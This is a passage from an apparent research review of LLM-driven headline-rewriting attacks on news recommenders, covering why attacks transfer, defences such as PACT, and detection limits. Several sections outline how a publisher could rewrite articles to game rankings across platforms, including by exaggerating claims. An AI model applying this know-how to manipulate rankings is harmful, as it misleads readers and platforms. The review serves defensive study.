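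Changing the encoder considerably changed the size of the preference but usually not its direction. When the same recommender ranked the same products with BERT and then with RoBERTa, the direction stayed the same in nine of twelve cases. The same rewrite can therefore have an advantage on recommenders with different encoders, though BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design and much training text in common. The rewrites weren't tuned to any recommender, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that word changes tuned to one product recommender failed on others with a different encoder.

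The preference can look larger than it is. The accuracy measure gives a full score for first place and 63% of that for second. If a recommender always ranked the machine version first and the human version second, the relative difference would be −45. Most of the values in this experiment could therefore come from the machine version ranking just one place higher.

### How training creates a shared preference

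Search models are similar enough to news recommenders that researchers can use them to test where such preferences come from. They score a passage by the dot product of a query vector and a passage vector, so the query takes the place of the reader. They also learn from pairs of right and wrong passages, much as a news recommender learns from clicked and unclicked articles.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 search models on 14 collections. The five models trained mainly on labelled answers favoured LLM-generated text in all 70 comparisons, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers then took three text encoders trained without such labels and fine-tuned them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages. The encoders favoured LLM-generated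 text in 16 of 42 comparisons before this training and in 38 afterwards.

Huang and colleagues trace this to differences in style between right and wrong passages. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as right are more predictable to a language model than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. If a stylistic feature helps to separate right passages from wrong ones, training builds it into the score, roughly as

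score ≈ match in meaning + reward for style

Passage vectors from search models fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its machine version. In each search model they examined, these shifts pointed in a fairly consistent direction, similar to the direction from wrong passages to right ones. In the terms used for news, d had a positive dot product with a direction that the model had learned to score highly.

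They also tested this by removing the direction from the vectors. If n is the average machine-minus-human shift, scaled to length one, the corrected passage vector is

v′ = v − (v · n) n

Averaged over five collections, the correction cut the preference for machine text by 90% in one model and by 33% to 52% in four others. The shared direction therefore accounts for much of the preference, but usually not all of it.

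News recommenders could learn a preference for certain writing styles in the same way, since a headline's wording affects who clicks on it. The strength of this preference may depend on which unclicked articles are used in training. When Huang and colleagues used only wrong passages that were right answers to other queries, the style preference averaged −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.097 for the usual mix. News recommenders take unclicked articles from the same page as the clicked one. Other readers will have clicked many of these, which makes them more like the first set of wrong passages, so the style preference may be weaker in news recommenders than in search.

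### The training data can reverse the preference

Models that share a text encoder don't necessarily rank the same kind of text higher. Xion and Nejdl tested one encoder, Contriever, after different kinds of training, using the same collection of questions, NQ320K, each time.

| Training of Contriever | Relative difference, first place |
|---|---|
| No labelled data | 18 |
| MS MARCO | −23 |
| NQ320K, human passages | 96 |
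| NQ320K, machine versions of the same passages | −50 |

The same encoder went from strongly favouring human text to clearly favouring machine text when only the training passages changed. The other three encoders also favoured human text after training on the human version of NQ320K. If two news platforms both use BERT but train it on data from different readers and headlines, the same rewrite could therefore raise an article's ranking on one platform and lower it on the other.

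The results for MS MARCO are less dependable. Xion and Nejdl say that training on it consistently moves rankings toward machine text, but in three of their eight comparisons rankings moved toward human text. Training also made some models much less accurate. One model's accuracy on human passages about scientific claims fell from 41.1 to 6.3, and the preferences of a model that rarely finds the right passage don't mean much. They used a public version of Contriever already trained on MS MARCO, and it didn't have this problem.

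### Predictable text is not the explanation

One popular explanation of source bias is that ranking models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to a language model, usually measured as lower perplexity. Xion and Nejdl tested whether search models give the higher score to the version of a text that is more predictable to them. They did so about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on scientific claims. Huang and colleagues did find a relationship over 57.6 million query-passage pairs, but the correlations were between −0.021 and −0.033, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

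The LANCE results support the same conclusion for news. For headlines and abstracts together, average perplexity was 144 for the original articles, 75 for Llama 3.1's plain rewrites and 80 for LANCE's rewrites. The two sets of rewrites were almost equally predictable, yet LANCE's rose in NAML's ranking and the plain ones fell. NAML must have responded to something in the wording other than its predictability.

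### The feedback loop

Zhou and colleagues also simulated what happens when users' choices among machine-written items become training data. In each round, the recommender ranks human and machine versions together, simulated users choose from the list, and the recommender trains on those choices. The share of machine text in users' histories follows its share of the choices in the previous round. The chance that a user looks at the item in place k is

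P(look) = k^(−η)

where a larger η means that users look less far down the list.

The preference for machine text grew with each round until it levelled off. On health products, the relative differences for the four BERT recommenders started between −37 and 5 and, without correction, reached −109 to −122, apparently late in the loop. Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points between the first and twentieth rounds in all twelve combinations of recommender and product category.

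The main simulation makes such growth almost inevitable because it sets η to infinity, so users see only the first item. If a machine version scores slightly above the human version, it gets every choice that either could have received. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend when they repeated the simulation with three click models learned from data, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this setting. None of the simulations involved real users.

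The histories alone are enough to strengthen the preference. Zhou and colleagues replaced a growing share of the items in users' histories with machine versions, without retraining, and the preference grew for all recommenders in all three categories. The geometry suggests why. Suppose a recommender averages the vectors of past items to get the reader vector u, and machine rewriting shifts every item by the same d. If a share p of the history is machine-written, the reader vector becomes u + p d, and the advantage of a machine version becomes

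(u + p d) · d = u · d + p |d|²

The last term is never negative. If u · d is −0.05 and |d|² is 0.25, machine text scores 0.05 lower than human text for a reader whose history is all human-written. When 40% of the history is machine-written, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, so machine text scores higher. The formula only approximates the recommenders in the simulation because they process histories as sequences. It fits NAML more closely because NAML uses a weighted sum.

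News articles expire within days, but reading histories last longer, so one publisher's machine-written articles, once read, could later help another's. The advantage would disappear if every publisher rewrote everything, because all candidates would shift together and their order would stay about the same.

### Why plain rewriting often fails on news

Under source bias, an article should rank higher after a language model rewrites it. But rewrites from plain prompting lowered articles' rankings in the LANCE experiments and made little difference when the experiments were later repeated.

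The results conflict partly because the two studies measured rank differently. Zhou and colleagues put the original and its rewrite in one list, where a tiny difference in score decides which comes first. Zhao and colleagues replaced the original and measured how far the article moved in the whole catalogue, where such a difference has little effect and a few bad rewrites can lower the average rank by thousands of places. Zhao's method could hide a small preference for machine text, but that doesn't explain why the average rank became clearly worse.

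Text length probably matters as well. Zhou and colleagues excluded product descriptions under 20 words because language models tend to expand short texts and change their meaning. Most headlines in the Microsoft News dataset are also under 20 words. A rewrite that changes a headline's meaning may remove the words that matched the article to its readers.

The top-50 results partly support this explanation. NAML was the only one of the three recommenders to use abstracts, and all six kinds of plain prompting raised its top-50 count, from 0.29 to between 0.43 and 0.50. On NRMS, all six lowered the count, from 0.11 to between 0.07 and 0.10, with the lowest count coming from the Llama model fine-tuned on news data. Source bias may therefore exist in news recommenders that use longer text, though these counts depend on a small number of articles.

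Another possible explanation is the training data. Readers of a news homepage may click more on headlines in a style that language models don't produce by default. Recommenders trained on those clicks would then learn to favour that style, just as search models trained on NQ320K learned to favour human text. Nobody has yet checked this by comparing the direction from unclicked to clicked headlines with the direction from human to machine wording.

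Source bias, the tendency to rank machine-written text higher, can't be the main cause of LANCE's transfer. Plain Llama rewrites are also machine-written, but only LANCE's rewrites rose in rank on average. LANCE must have learned something more specific from the rankings.

### Negative, neutral and positive rewrites

Tone may be one reason the same rewrite works on several recommenders. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the target articles using the explorer's style, sentiment and voice prompts. GPT-4o then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted how many of each improved the article's rank. Negative and neutral versions succeeded more often than positive ones on all three recommenders. The paper shows these counts only in a bar chart, without exact numbers.

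These are counts of successes, not success rates. The sentiment prompts specified each tone once, so their counts should be roughly comparable. The style and voice prompts didn't control the tone. If GPT-4o labelled most of those versions neutral, as seems likely for news, neutral versions would have had more chances to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that negative news arouses curiosity, neutral news is easier for a recommender to classify, and positive news lacks urgency and so gets fewer clicks, comments and shares, but they didn't test any of these explanations. Comments and shares can't have affected the experiment, because the dataset records neither. The rewritten versions couldn't have gained clicks of their own either, because the recommenders were frozen. At most, the recommenders had learned from earlier clicks to associate certain tones with success.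 Field experiments on headlines are a better test of whether readers respond to tone in this way.

A simpler explanation is that positive versions may do worse because they lose more of the original meaning. Much news is about crime, disasters and conflict, and a positive version of such a story has to depart further from the original than a negative or neutral one. Comparing success rates separately for originally positive, neutral and negative articles would help to tell the two explanations apart.

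Zhao and colleagues call the pattern unique to news and say positive descriptions work better in online shops. But adding positive words to Amazon titles didn't raise the products' exposure, so the contrast is weaker than they claim.

Still, the same pattern appeared on all three architectures, as one would expect if they had all learned to give higher scores to the same tone. The pattern doesn't show where this preference came from, since all three used the same encoder and clicks.

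### Do language models from different companies share these preferences?

Platforms are starting to use large language models to choose content directly, without a separate text encoder and reader vector. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models for News Recommendation*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that a headline's framing could influence such a system, but they ran no experiments.

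Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from social media in *Polarization by Default*. They gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model to recommend ten from each set. Six prompts asked for different kinds of posts, such as engaging or informative ones. The paper reports 540,000 selections, but its design implies that the models saw 540,000 posts and selected 54,000.

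All three models favoured polarising posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected posts scored higher than the full set by an average of 0.127 for Claude and 0.134 for both Gemini and GPT-4o Mini. When the prompt asked for engaging posts, all three also favoured negative ones, with a shift of −0.153 for Claude, −0.134 for Gemini and −0.027 for GPT-4o Mini on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt asked for informative posts, they slightly favoured positive ones on average. The treatment of toxic posts also depended on the prompt, and Claude and Gemini changed more between prompts than GPT-4o Mini did.

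Models from different companies therefore share some preferences, and their preference for negative posts resembles the LANCE result. But a publisher couldn't rely on it, because the platform's instructions can reverse it. The audit also compared different posts, not different wordings of the same post. The models favoured news and social issues over daily life, so part of the preference for polarising posts may come from their topics, which a rewrite can't change. The selections weren't personalised either, so the audit doesn't show how much a reader's own interests would weaken these effects.

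### Weighing the causes

All the candidate causes were present when Zhao and colleagues tested LANCE on other recommenders, yet the attack lost most of its rank gain on NAML and NRMS. These causes can make some transfer likely, but recommenders that share all of them can still respond differently to the same rewrite.

Whether an attack transfers probably depends on the encoder for some attacks and on the training data for others. A word-substitution attack can exploit how one encoder handles a misspelling or a rare synonym, and another encoder may handle it differently. Many encoders can represent a general style, such as a more negative tone, so whether that style helps depends on whether users in the training data clicked more on articles written that way. This would fit with tuned product titles failing across encoders and with the mostly consistent preferences that Zhou and colleagues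 found with BERT and RoBERTa. It remains a hypothesis for news, where no one has varied the encoder and the click data separately.

If recommenders learn similar preferences for style from similar clicks, a publisher would have the best chance of transfer by changing an article's style broadly and targeting platforms whose readers click on similar things, even if those platforms use different encoders. For defence, Chen and colleagues suggest that if different rewriting attacks exploit the same stylistic cues, training a recommender to ignore some of those cues may also weaken attacks it has never encountered.

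## What defence experiments show about shared weaknesses

If a recommender trained to resist some rewriting attacks also resists attacks left out of the training, the attacks probably exploit something in common, though the training may instead have made the recommender less responsive to wording in general. For news, the main evidence comes from PACT, a defence designed by Chen and colleagues. It cut LANCE's rank gain by 44% to 95%, and it kept more than nine tenths of that effect when its training included no LANCE rewrites. This suggests that several attacks exploit the same weakness within a single recommender. The experiments don't test whether different recommenders share that weakness.

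### How PACT trains a recommender

PACT continues training a finished recommender on the same click log, with rewritten headlines added. Chen and colleagues collected the rewrites from 16 sources, each a combination of a language model and a way of rewriting. Eight sources used Qwen3.6 with instructions to write in a certain tone or newspaper's style. Four used another model, Muse-Glimmer, to make headlines positive, negative, neutral or attention-grabbing. The last four were complete attacks, LANCE and ATR-2FT, each built once on Mistral and once on Olmo. A screening step discarded rewrites that changed names, events, quantities or attributions.

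Each time an article comes up in training, PACT picks one of its rewrites at random and compares the two scores for the same reader:

penalty = [(score of rewrite − score of original) / τ]²

The constant τ is the typical spread of the recommender's scores, so the penalty is comparable between recommenders that score on different scales. Because of the square, a rewrite that lowers the score costs as much as one that raises it. The total loss is

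total loss = click loss + λ (D₊ + D₋) / 2

where D₊ is the mean penalty for articles the reader clicked, D₋ is the mean penalty for articles the reader ignored, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The click loss is the ordinary one for news recommenders, and it uses only the original headlines:

click loss = −log [ exp(score of clicked article) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates ]

Without the click loss, the recommender could bring the penalty to zero by giving every article the same score.

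Picking one rewrite at random each time reduces the computation needed for training without changing the training objective. If an article has three rewrites with penalties of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, a random pick has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as the average over all three. Once trained, the recommender runs as before, so readers face no extra delay.

The penalty bears most heavily on the kind of gain a publisher needs. As before, a rewrite that shifts the article vector by d changes a reader's score by u · d. Averaged over readers, the squared change is

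mean of (u · d)² = (ū · d)² + variance of u · d

where ū is the average reader vector. Suppose a rewrite raises the scores of three readers by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean of the squares is 0.27. The mean gain of 0.5 accounts for 0.25 of this, and the differences between readers for only 0.02. Training can therefore reduce the penalty most by removing the gain that all readers share, and a publisher with one headline for everybody depends on that shared gain.

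### Attacks left out of the training

Chen and colleagues built all their test attacks on Gemma 4 and kept every Gemma model out of the defence. The table shows the results for LANCE. In the rows marked "without LANCE", they also removed both LANCE sources from the training pool.

| | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank gain, undefended | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| Rank gain, PACT | 205 | 1,271 | 50 |
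| Rank gain, PACT without LANCE | 299 | 1,354 | 128 |
| Boost success rate, undefended | 0.571 | 0.614 | 0.566 |
| Boost success rate, PACT | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.533 |
| Boost success rate, PACT without LANCE | 0.531 | 0.560 | 0.538 |
| Top-50 count, undefended | 0.134 | 0.315 | 0.150 |
| Top-50 count, PACT | 0.095 | 0.235 | 0.120 |

PACT lowered the boost success rate by only three to six percentage points, but this removed between half and two thirds of the attack's success above the chance level of 0.5.

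The defence lost 78 to 94 places when LANCE was left out, and 77 to 88 when ATR-2FT was left out. In all six cases, PACT kept 88% to 92% of its effect on rank gain.

This is a fairly gentle test, because LANCE and ATR-2FT are related. Both learn from a recommender which wordings it ranks highly, so when one was missing from the pool, the other still supplied rewrites tuned for rank. Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test as part of studying how the make-up of the pool matters, training only on rewrites that had no feedback from any recommender. The table gives rank gains averaged over LANCE, ATR-2FT and plain prompting. The undefended figures are averages calculated from their separate results.

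| Rewrites used in the defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 854 | 1,420 | 416 |
| One prompted source | 372 | 896 | 125 |
| Twelve prompted sources | 238 | 747 | 19 |
| Four trained attacks | 187 | 678 | −54 |
| All 16 sources | 53 | 754 | −198 |

The twelve prompted sources achieved 77% of the full pool's reduction on NAML, 65% on LSTUR and slightly over 100% on NRMS. Mistral with an ordinary rewriting instruction achieved 47% to 79% on its own. So untuned rewrites can give a recommender considerable protection against tuned attacks.

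The figures are averages over five runs, and Chen and colleagues found PACT's lead over other defences statistically significant. However, all the runs used the same 300 target articles, so the significance tests account for random variation in training but not for variation in which articles the attacker wants to promote.

### Shared cues or indifference to wording

The success of that single ordinary source casts doubt on the idea of a specific shared weakness. Perhaps any training on paraphrases makes a recommender less sensitive to phrasing, which would weaken every attack that relies on phrasing. The experiment also lacks a control recommender trained for as long as the defended ones but without the penalty. The defended recommenders had two more passes over the click data than the undefended ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training alone.

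The results for plain prompting suggest that PACT did more than make the recommenders less sensitive to wording. If that were its only effect, plain rewrites by Gemma 4 should have moved articles less in either direction. On NRMS, the rewrites did raise articles by less, 91 places instead of 196. On NAML and LSTUR, where the rewrites had already lowered articles, they lowered them further with PACT, by 310 places instead of 98 on NAML and by 565 instead of 384 on LSTUR.

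Compared with the undefended recommenders, PACT lowered plain rewrites by 105 to 212 places on average and LANCE's rewrites by 909 to 1,239. The recommenders may have learned to mark down a shared cue that is common in machine-written headlines, and LANCE's headlines may contain much more of it. This is only an inference from mean ranks, and nobody has tested the defended recommenders on headlines reworded by people.

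If this reading is right, Chen and colleagues count a harm caused by the defence as a benefit, because they treat a lower rank gain as better even when it is below zero. The full pool's average of −198 on LSTUR comes almost entirely from plain rewrites, which fall by 565 places. A publisher who asks a language model for a clearer headline, with no attack in mind, would lose more places on a defended LSTUR than on an undefended one.

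Chen and colleagues report top-50 counts only for rewritten headlines, so part of the fall in these counts could come from the defended recommenders ranking these 300 articles lower whatever the wording. LANCE's counts were also small even on the undefended recommenders, where they were below the chance level of 0.35.

Recommendation quality hardly changed. Chen and colleagues measured it with nDCG, which gives more credit the closer a clicked article is to the top of the list. For the first ten places, nDCG fell by 0.30% on NAML and 0.84% on NRMS, and rose by 0.51% on LSTUR. The largest loss on any measure was 1.26%, on NRMS. These measurements were taken with LANCE's headlines in place, but only 300 of the 42,416 articles had changed, so the results for unaltered news are probably similar.

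So whatever PACT removed had helped attackers considerably but did little to help predict clicks. That is consistent with the fragile patterns that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues described. It is also consistent with the recommenders being indifferent to style, provided that they still respond to topic.

### The SheepDog and Source Bias defences

Chen and colleagues compared PACT with two older defences, which they adapted to news recommendation. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, designed SheepDog for fake-news detectors, which often judge an article by its style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer. On one dataset, this cut a RoBERTa-based detector's F1 score from 82 to 52. (F1 accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) SheepDog trains the detector on each article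 alongside two rewrites in different tones and penalises it if its verdicts on the three versions differ.

On the same disguised articles, SheepDog scored 86. A version without the rewrites scored 53, so the rewrites produced nearly all of the improvement. The gains on two other datasets were much smaller, from 76 to 81 and from 71 to 74. SheepDog was trained on four tones and tested on imitations of particular publishers, so its protection carried over to styles outside the training. However, GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test versions, which made this test less strict than PACT's.

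A fake news detector loses nothing in principle by ignoring style, because whether a story is true doesn't depend on its style. A recommender that ignores style may lose information about taste, since a reader may prefer dry headlines to excitable ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they keep the click loss alongside the penalty.

The defence called Source Bias aims to stop recommenders from favouring machine-written text. In *Source Echo Chamber*, the first version of their study of product recommenders, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) penalised the absolute difference in score between an original description and a machine rewrite. They did the same for rewritten purchase histories and added a term that keeps different users' vectors apart. On health products, the recommenders' average preference for one kind of text over the other fell from about 105 to 11, on a scale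 with a maximum of 200. The first penalty, on candidate items, mattered most. Without it, the preference returned to more than 120 on three of the four recommenders.

In the news experiment, both older defences were trained only on Mistral's prompted rewrites. They still reduced LANCE's rank gain (SheepDog's figure is first in each pair) by 51% and 56% on NAML, 26% and 23% on NRMS, and 44% and 41% on LSTUR. PACT did better than both in all nine combinations of attack and recommender. Under LANCE, its boost success rate was up to 3.0 percentage points lower than that of the better older defence.

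PACT had the advantage of training on the kinds of attack it then faced. A fairer comparison is between PACT with one Mistral source and Source Bias, which used the same sort of rewrites. Averaged over the three attacks, the remaining rank gains for PACT and Source Bias respectively were 372 and 282 places on NAML, 896 and 995 on NRMS, and 125 and 138 on LSTUR. Neither defence was clearly better. PACT's lead therefore seems to come from the variety of its rewrites rather than its form of penalty. This again suggests that different attacks exploit somewhat different cues as well as common ones.

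### Attacks retrained on the defended recommenders

An attacker may learn that a platform has a defence and tune a new attack against it. Chen and colleagues simulated this by retraining LANCE and ATR-2FT with feedback from each defended recommender. The table shows rank gains on recommenders defended with PACT.

| Attack | Recommender | Tuned on undefended version | Tuned on defended version |
|---|---|---|---|
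| LANCE | NAML | 204.8 | 212.7 |
| LANCE | NRMS | 1,270.8 | 1,248.5 |
| LANCE | LSTUR | 50.2 | 46.8 |
| ATR-2FT | NAML | 265.0 | 258.4 |
| ATR-2FT | NRMS | 900.7 | 884.2 |
| ATR-2FT | LSTUR | −79.2 | −72.6 |

Retraining helped the attacker in two of six cases, by at most eight places, and hurt in the other four. An attacker who got a worse result from retraining would keep the old headlines, so these numbers don't measure the worst case. Retrained LANCE also searched the same range of styles, sentiments and voices as before, many of which the defence had already covered. Chen and colleagues didn't test a more determined attacker, who would look for wordings unlike those in the pool or use a word-substitution attack that keeps querying the recommender about each headline.

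In the table, headlines transferred from an undefended recommender to a defended one achieve 96% to 107% of what a locally tuned attack achieves (leaving out ATR-2FT on LSTUR, where both results are negative). That is far more than LANCE retained between architectures in most cases. The high transfer isn't surprising, since each defended recommender started as a copy of the undefended one.

Chen and colleagues never test a headline tuned on NAML against NRMS or LSTUR. In their results, several attacks exploit a common weakness in the same recommender, but that weakness could differ from one recommender to the next. The same defence left 56% of LANCE's gain on NRMS and only 5% on LSTUR, which gives some reason to think it does.

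A defence experiment could directly test whether NRMS and NAML share a weakness. A developer would train one NAML model on rewrites tuned on NRMS and a second on the same number of untuned rewrites, then attack both with rewrites tuned on NAML. Training on untuned rewrites already gives a lot of protection, so only the extra protection from the NRMS rewrites would be evidence of a shared weakness.

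### Correcting the text before ranking

A platform could also clean up the text instead of changing the recommender. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct the spelling, grammar and odd word choices in altered product titles before RecFormer ranked the products. The table shows the exposure of sports products in the first 50 recommendations, which was 0.28% with the original titles.

| Attack | What it changes | Altered title | After proofreading |
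|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | letters | 1.49% | 0.35% |
| PuncAttack | punctuation | 1.14% | 0.40% |
| BertAttack | words | 1.37% | 1.07% |
| TextFooler | words | 1.55% | 1.51% |

Across sports products, beauty products and toys, proofreading removed 77% to 94% of the extra exposure from typos and stray punctuation, but only 3% to 35% of that from swapped words. A proofreader can easily spot and correct a misspelling, but when "canny" replaces "smart", both are correct English words, and a proofreader who hasn't seen the original title can't know the word was changed.

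These results limit how much a common weakness can explain. Typos and synonyms both raised exposure on the same recommender, but a defence that nearly eliminated the typo attack barely weakened the synonym attack on sports products. PACT's pool contains only fluent rewrites, so its results provide little evidence about either attack.

Nobody has tried proofreading against LANCE, but it would probably do very little because LANCE produces complete, fluent headlines with nothing to correct. A platform could go further and have a language model rephrase every headline in one house style for the recommender, and still show readers the publisher's version. The attacker's wording would then matter less, although any fact or emphasis that remained after the rephrasing could still affect the rank.

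### Detecting rewritten articles

Because LANCE's rewrites are more predictable to a language model than the original articles, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a platform could detect them. They used GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each word or word piece in a text, given the words before it. They then trained a small neural network on these probabilities to tell originals from rewrites, using 70% of the texts, and tested it on the rest.

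The detector was right more than 70% of the time for rewrites aimed at NAML and less often for those aimed at NRMS and LSTUR. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the two kinds of text were equally common, as the design implies. Only NAML used abstracts as well as headlines, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that headlines alone give the detector too little text. ATR-2FT's rewrites were easier to detect than LANCE's.

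Even these modest results overstate how well the detector works. One version was trained on LANCE's rewrites and another on ATR-2FT's, so each had examples of the attack it had to find. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a detector trained on one attack recognises the other, which would have been another way to look for common features.

A bigger problem for a platform is that manipulated articles are presumably rare. Suppose 1% of articles are manipulated and the detector is right 70% of the time about both manipulated and ordinary articles. Among 10,000 articles, it correctly flags 70 of the 100 manipulated ones. It also flags 30% of the 9,900 others, or 2,970. The share of flagged articles that are really manipulated is then

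70 / (70 + 2,970) ≈ 2.3%

The platform would have to check about 43 flagged articles for each manipulated one it found, and it would still miss 30 of the 100 manipulated articles. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.7% of ordinary articles.

### Honest publishers who use AI

Some detectors do reach such low rates, but they detect machine writing, not manipulation. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published between June and September 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly written by AI. An outside test put its false-alarm rate at 0.08%, so few of these labels are likely to be mistakes on purely human text. (Some of the researchers work for the company that makes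 Pangram.)

Suppose that 1% of articles are manipulated with a language model and another 9% come from publishers who use one honestly. A perfect detector of machine text would flag all 10%, and nine out of ten flagged articles would come from honest publishers. Better detection can't fix this, because the detector identifies machine text rather than manipulation. Smaller newspapers would also be flagged at a higher rate, since Russell and colleagues found AI use in 9.3% of articles from newspapers with a circulation under 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones.

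A detector that relies on predictability would also have little chance of distinguishing an attack from an ordinary AI edit, because LANCE's rewrites were about as predictable as Llama's plain ones.

Very light editing by a language model can trigger a detector. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish 300 texts written by people. GLTR, which also measures how predictable the words are, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. When the older Llama 2 made such changes, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 65%. A newspaper that only uses a language model to proofread its copy could therefore look much like one that uses it to generate copy. On a platform that used the proofreading defence, every headline could also look machine-written unless the detector ran first.

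Some detectors also wrongly flag text written without any machine help. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. The four that rely on word probabilities flagged at least 99.8% of them, while one of the others, Binoculars, flagged almost none. After professional editors revised the manuscripts by hand, some detectors flagged more of them and others fewer. Park and colleagues used the detectors as supplied, without adjusting them to academic writing. Zhao and colleagues trained their detector on news, so it should do better on similar articles, but a platform would have to keep checking it on new publishers and subjects.

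Asking publishers to declare their use of AI would help only if they complied. Russell and colleagues found a disclosure in seven of 200 sampled articles that Pangram had flagged.

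## What rewriting does to the credibility of recommended news

A rewriting attack can mislead readers by making a true article less accurate or by lifting a false article above true ones. Inaccurate wording affects everyone who reads the headline, even if the article's rank never changes. Lifting a false article can do harm even if the rewrite leaves it exactly as false as before. Rank gain alone doesn't measure damage to credibility, because an accurate rewrite of a true article can take readers from competitors without misinforming anyone.

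### A stronger claim in similar words

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their attack by rewriting the headline "New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health" as "New Discovery: Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" The rewrite keeps the topic but presents a study's tentative finding as a discovery, drops "moderate", and changes "may benefit" to "can save". Someone with a heart condition could take quite different advice from the two headlines.

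The pair illustrates the idea of an attack and may not be actual output from LANCE. It still fits the paper's definition, which requires only that the content stay similar to the original. The instruction to preserve the meaning doesn't guarantee that the rewrite will preserve it.

### What similarity scores measure

Zhao and colleagues check the rewrites with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word. It gives each word a vector adjusted for context, finds the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities:

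score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_n) / n

Here m₁ to m_n are the best matches for the n words of one text. The full measure does this in both directions and combines the results.

Suppose a rewrite changes one word of a ten-word headline. If the nine unchanged words match almost perfectly and the new word has a similarity of 0.7 to the old one, the average similarity score is about 0.97. That score doesn't reflect whether the changed word was a minor adjective or the word that made the claim tentative. An accurate paraphrase that changes every word can easily score lower than a rewrite that makes the headline false by changing one word.

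*BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, acknowledges that it has difficulty detecting factual errors. It gave high scores to translations that replaced Monday with Tuesday or German with English. BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. In an example from *FinNuE* (2025), two financial sentences whose figures differed by 0.44 percentage points scored 0.964, while two whose figures differed by 36 points scored 0.976. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier test in which BERTScore and a similar measure rated sentences and their negations as highly similar.

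*MedMeta* (2026) compares sound medical conclusions by language models with false ones. For five of the six models, the false conclusions scored at least as high as the sound ones, and all the averages were between 0.835 and 0.855.

LANCE's rewrites had a similarity score of 0.649 on both NAML and NRMS. Zhao and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they give no score for two unrelated articles or for a deliberately falsified headline, so the score is hard to interpret. It can't be compared with the medical scores either, because scores depend on which language model supplies the vectors. All ten rewriting methods in their comparison scored between 0.634 and 0.698. Their other two similarity measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, count shared words and word sequences. According to *TRUE* (2022), earlier research found that such measures correlate only weakly with factual consistency.

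### The GPT-4o judge

Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge for 100 news stories. For each story, GPT-4o chose which of three texts best preserved the original meaning: LANCE's rewrite, a rewrite by the rival attack ATR-2FT, or a random article from the same category. They repeated this five times per story in random order and gave a point to the text with the most votes. LANCE's rewrites won the most points.

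This result shows that LANCE's rewrites are usually closer to the original than the alternatives, but the alternatives were weak. A random article is about something else, so the only meaningful comparison was with ATR-2FT, which used a much smaller language model and produced text less fluent than the original news. GPT-4o could give LANCE a perfect score even if every one of its rewrites exaggerated. For example, the coffee headline about saving your heart would still be closer to the original than a random health story.

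GPT-4o had also written the rewrites that LANCE learned from, so it may have favoured a style close to its own. A better test would check each rewrite separately for claims that the original doesn't support. It would also compare the results for rewrites that rose in rank with the results for those that didn't, since exaggeration may help a rewrite rise.

### When people check the rewrites

Research on attacks against credibility classifiers, which label text as credible or not, includes a few manual checks of whether altered texts keep their meaning. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) presents BODEGA, a benchmark for such attacks that scores each altered text partly by its similarity to the original. The researchers examined 80 successful alterations, the 20 with the highest scores in each of four tasks, and judged that 82.5%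 had kept their meaning. Even among these top-scoring examples, about one in six had changed substantially. One changed the date of a film from 1986 to 1987.

The 82.5% would be lower by the standards of news. It includes 15 alterations that affected only minor sentences of a longer text, because these didn't change whether the text as a whole was credible. But one of them introduced a factual error, changing a report that the Syrian army had retaken east Aleppo to say south Aleppo. Only 45 of the 80 alterations were purely synonyms, typos or grammatical slips.

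These were word-substitution attacks, and a fluent rewriting model may make different mistakes. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tested TREPAT, which uses language models to suggest changes. Two linguists compared its altered texts with those of the best word-substitution attack. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning to the original 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This again compares two attacks, so it doesn't show what share of TREPAT's texts were accurate.

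### Screening for facts

Chen and colleagues checked PACT's training rewrites more directly, screening them for changes to entities, events, quantities, time qualifications and attribution. This should catch many errors that BERTScore misses, such as a wrong day or a missing source. The coffee rewrite would probably fail because it drops the study. But the list doesn't include certainty, so a rewrite that only changed "may" to "will" could pass.

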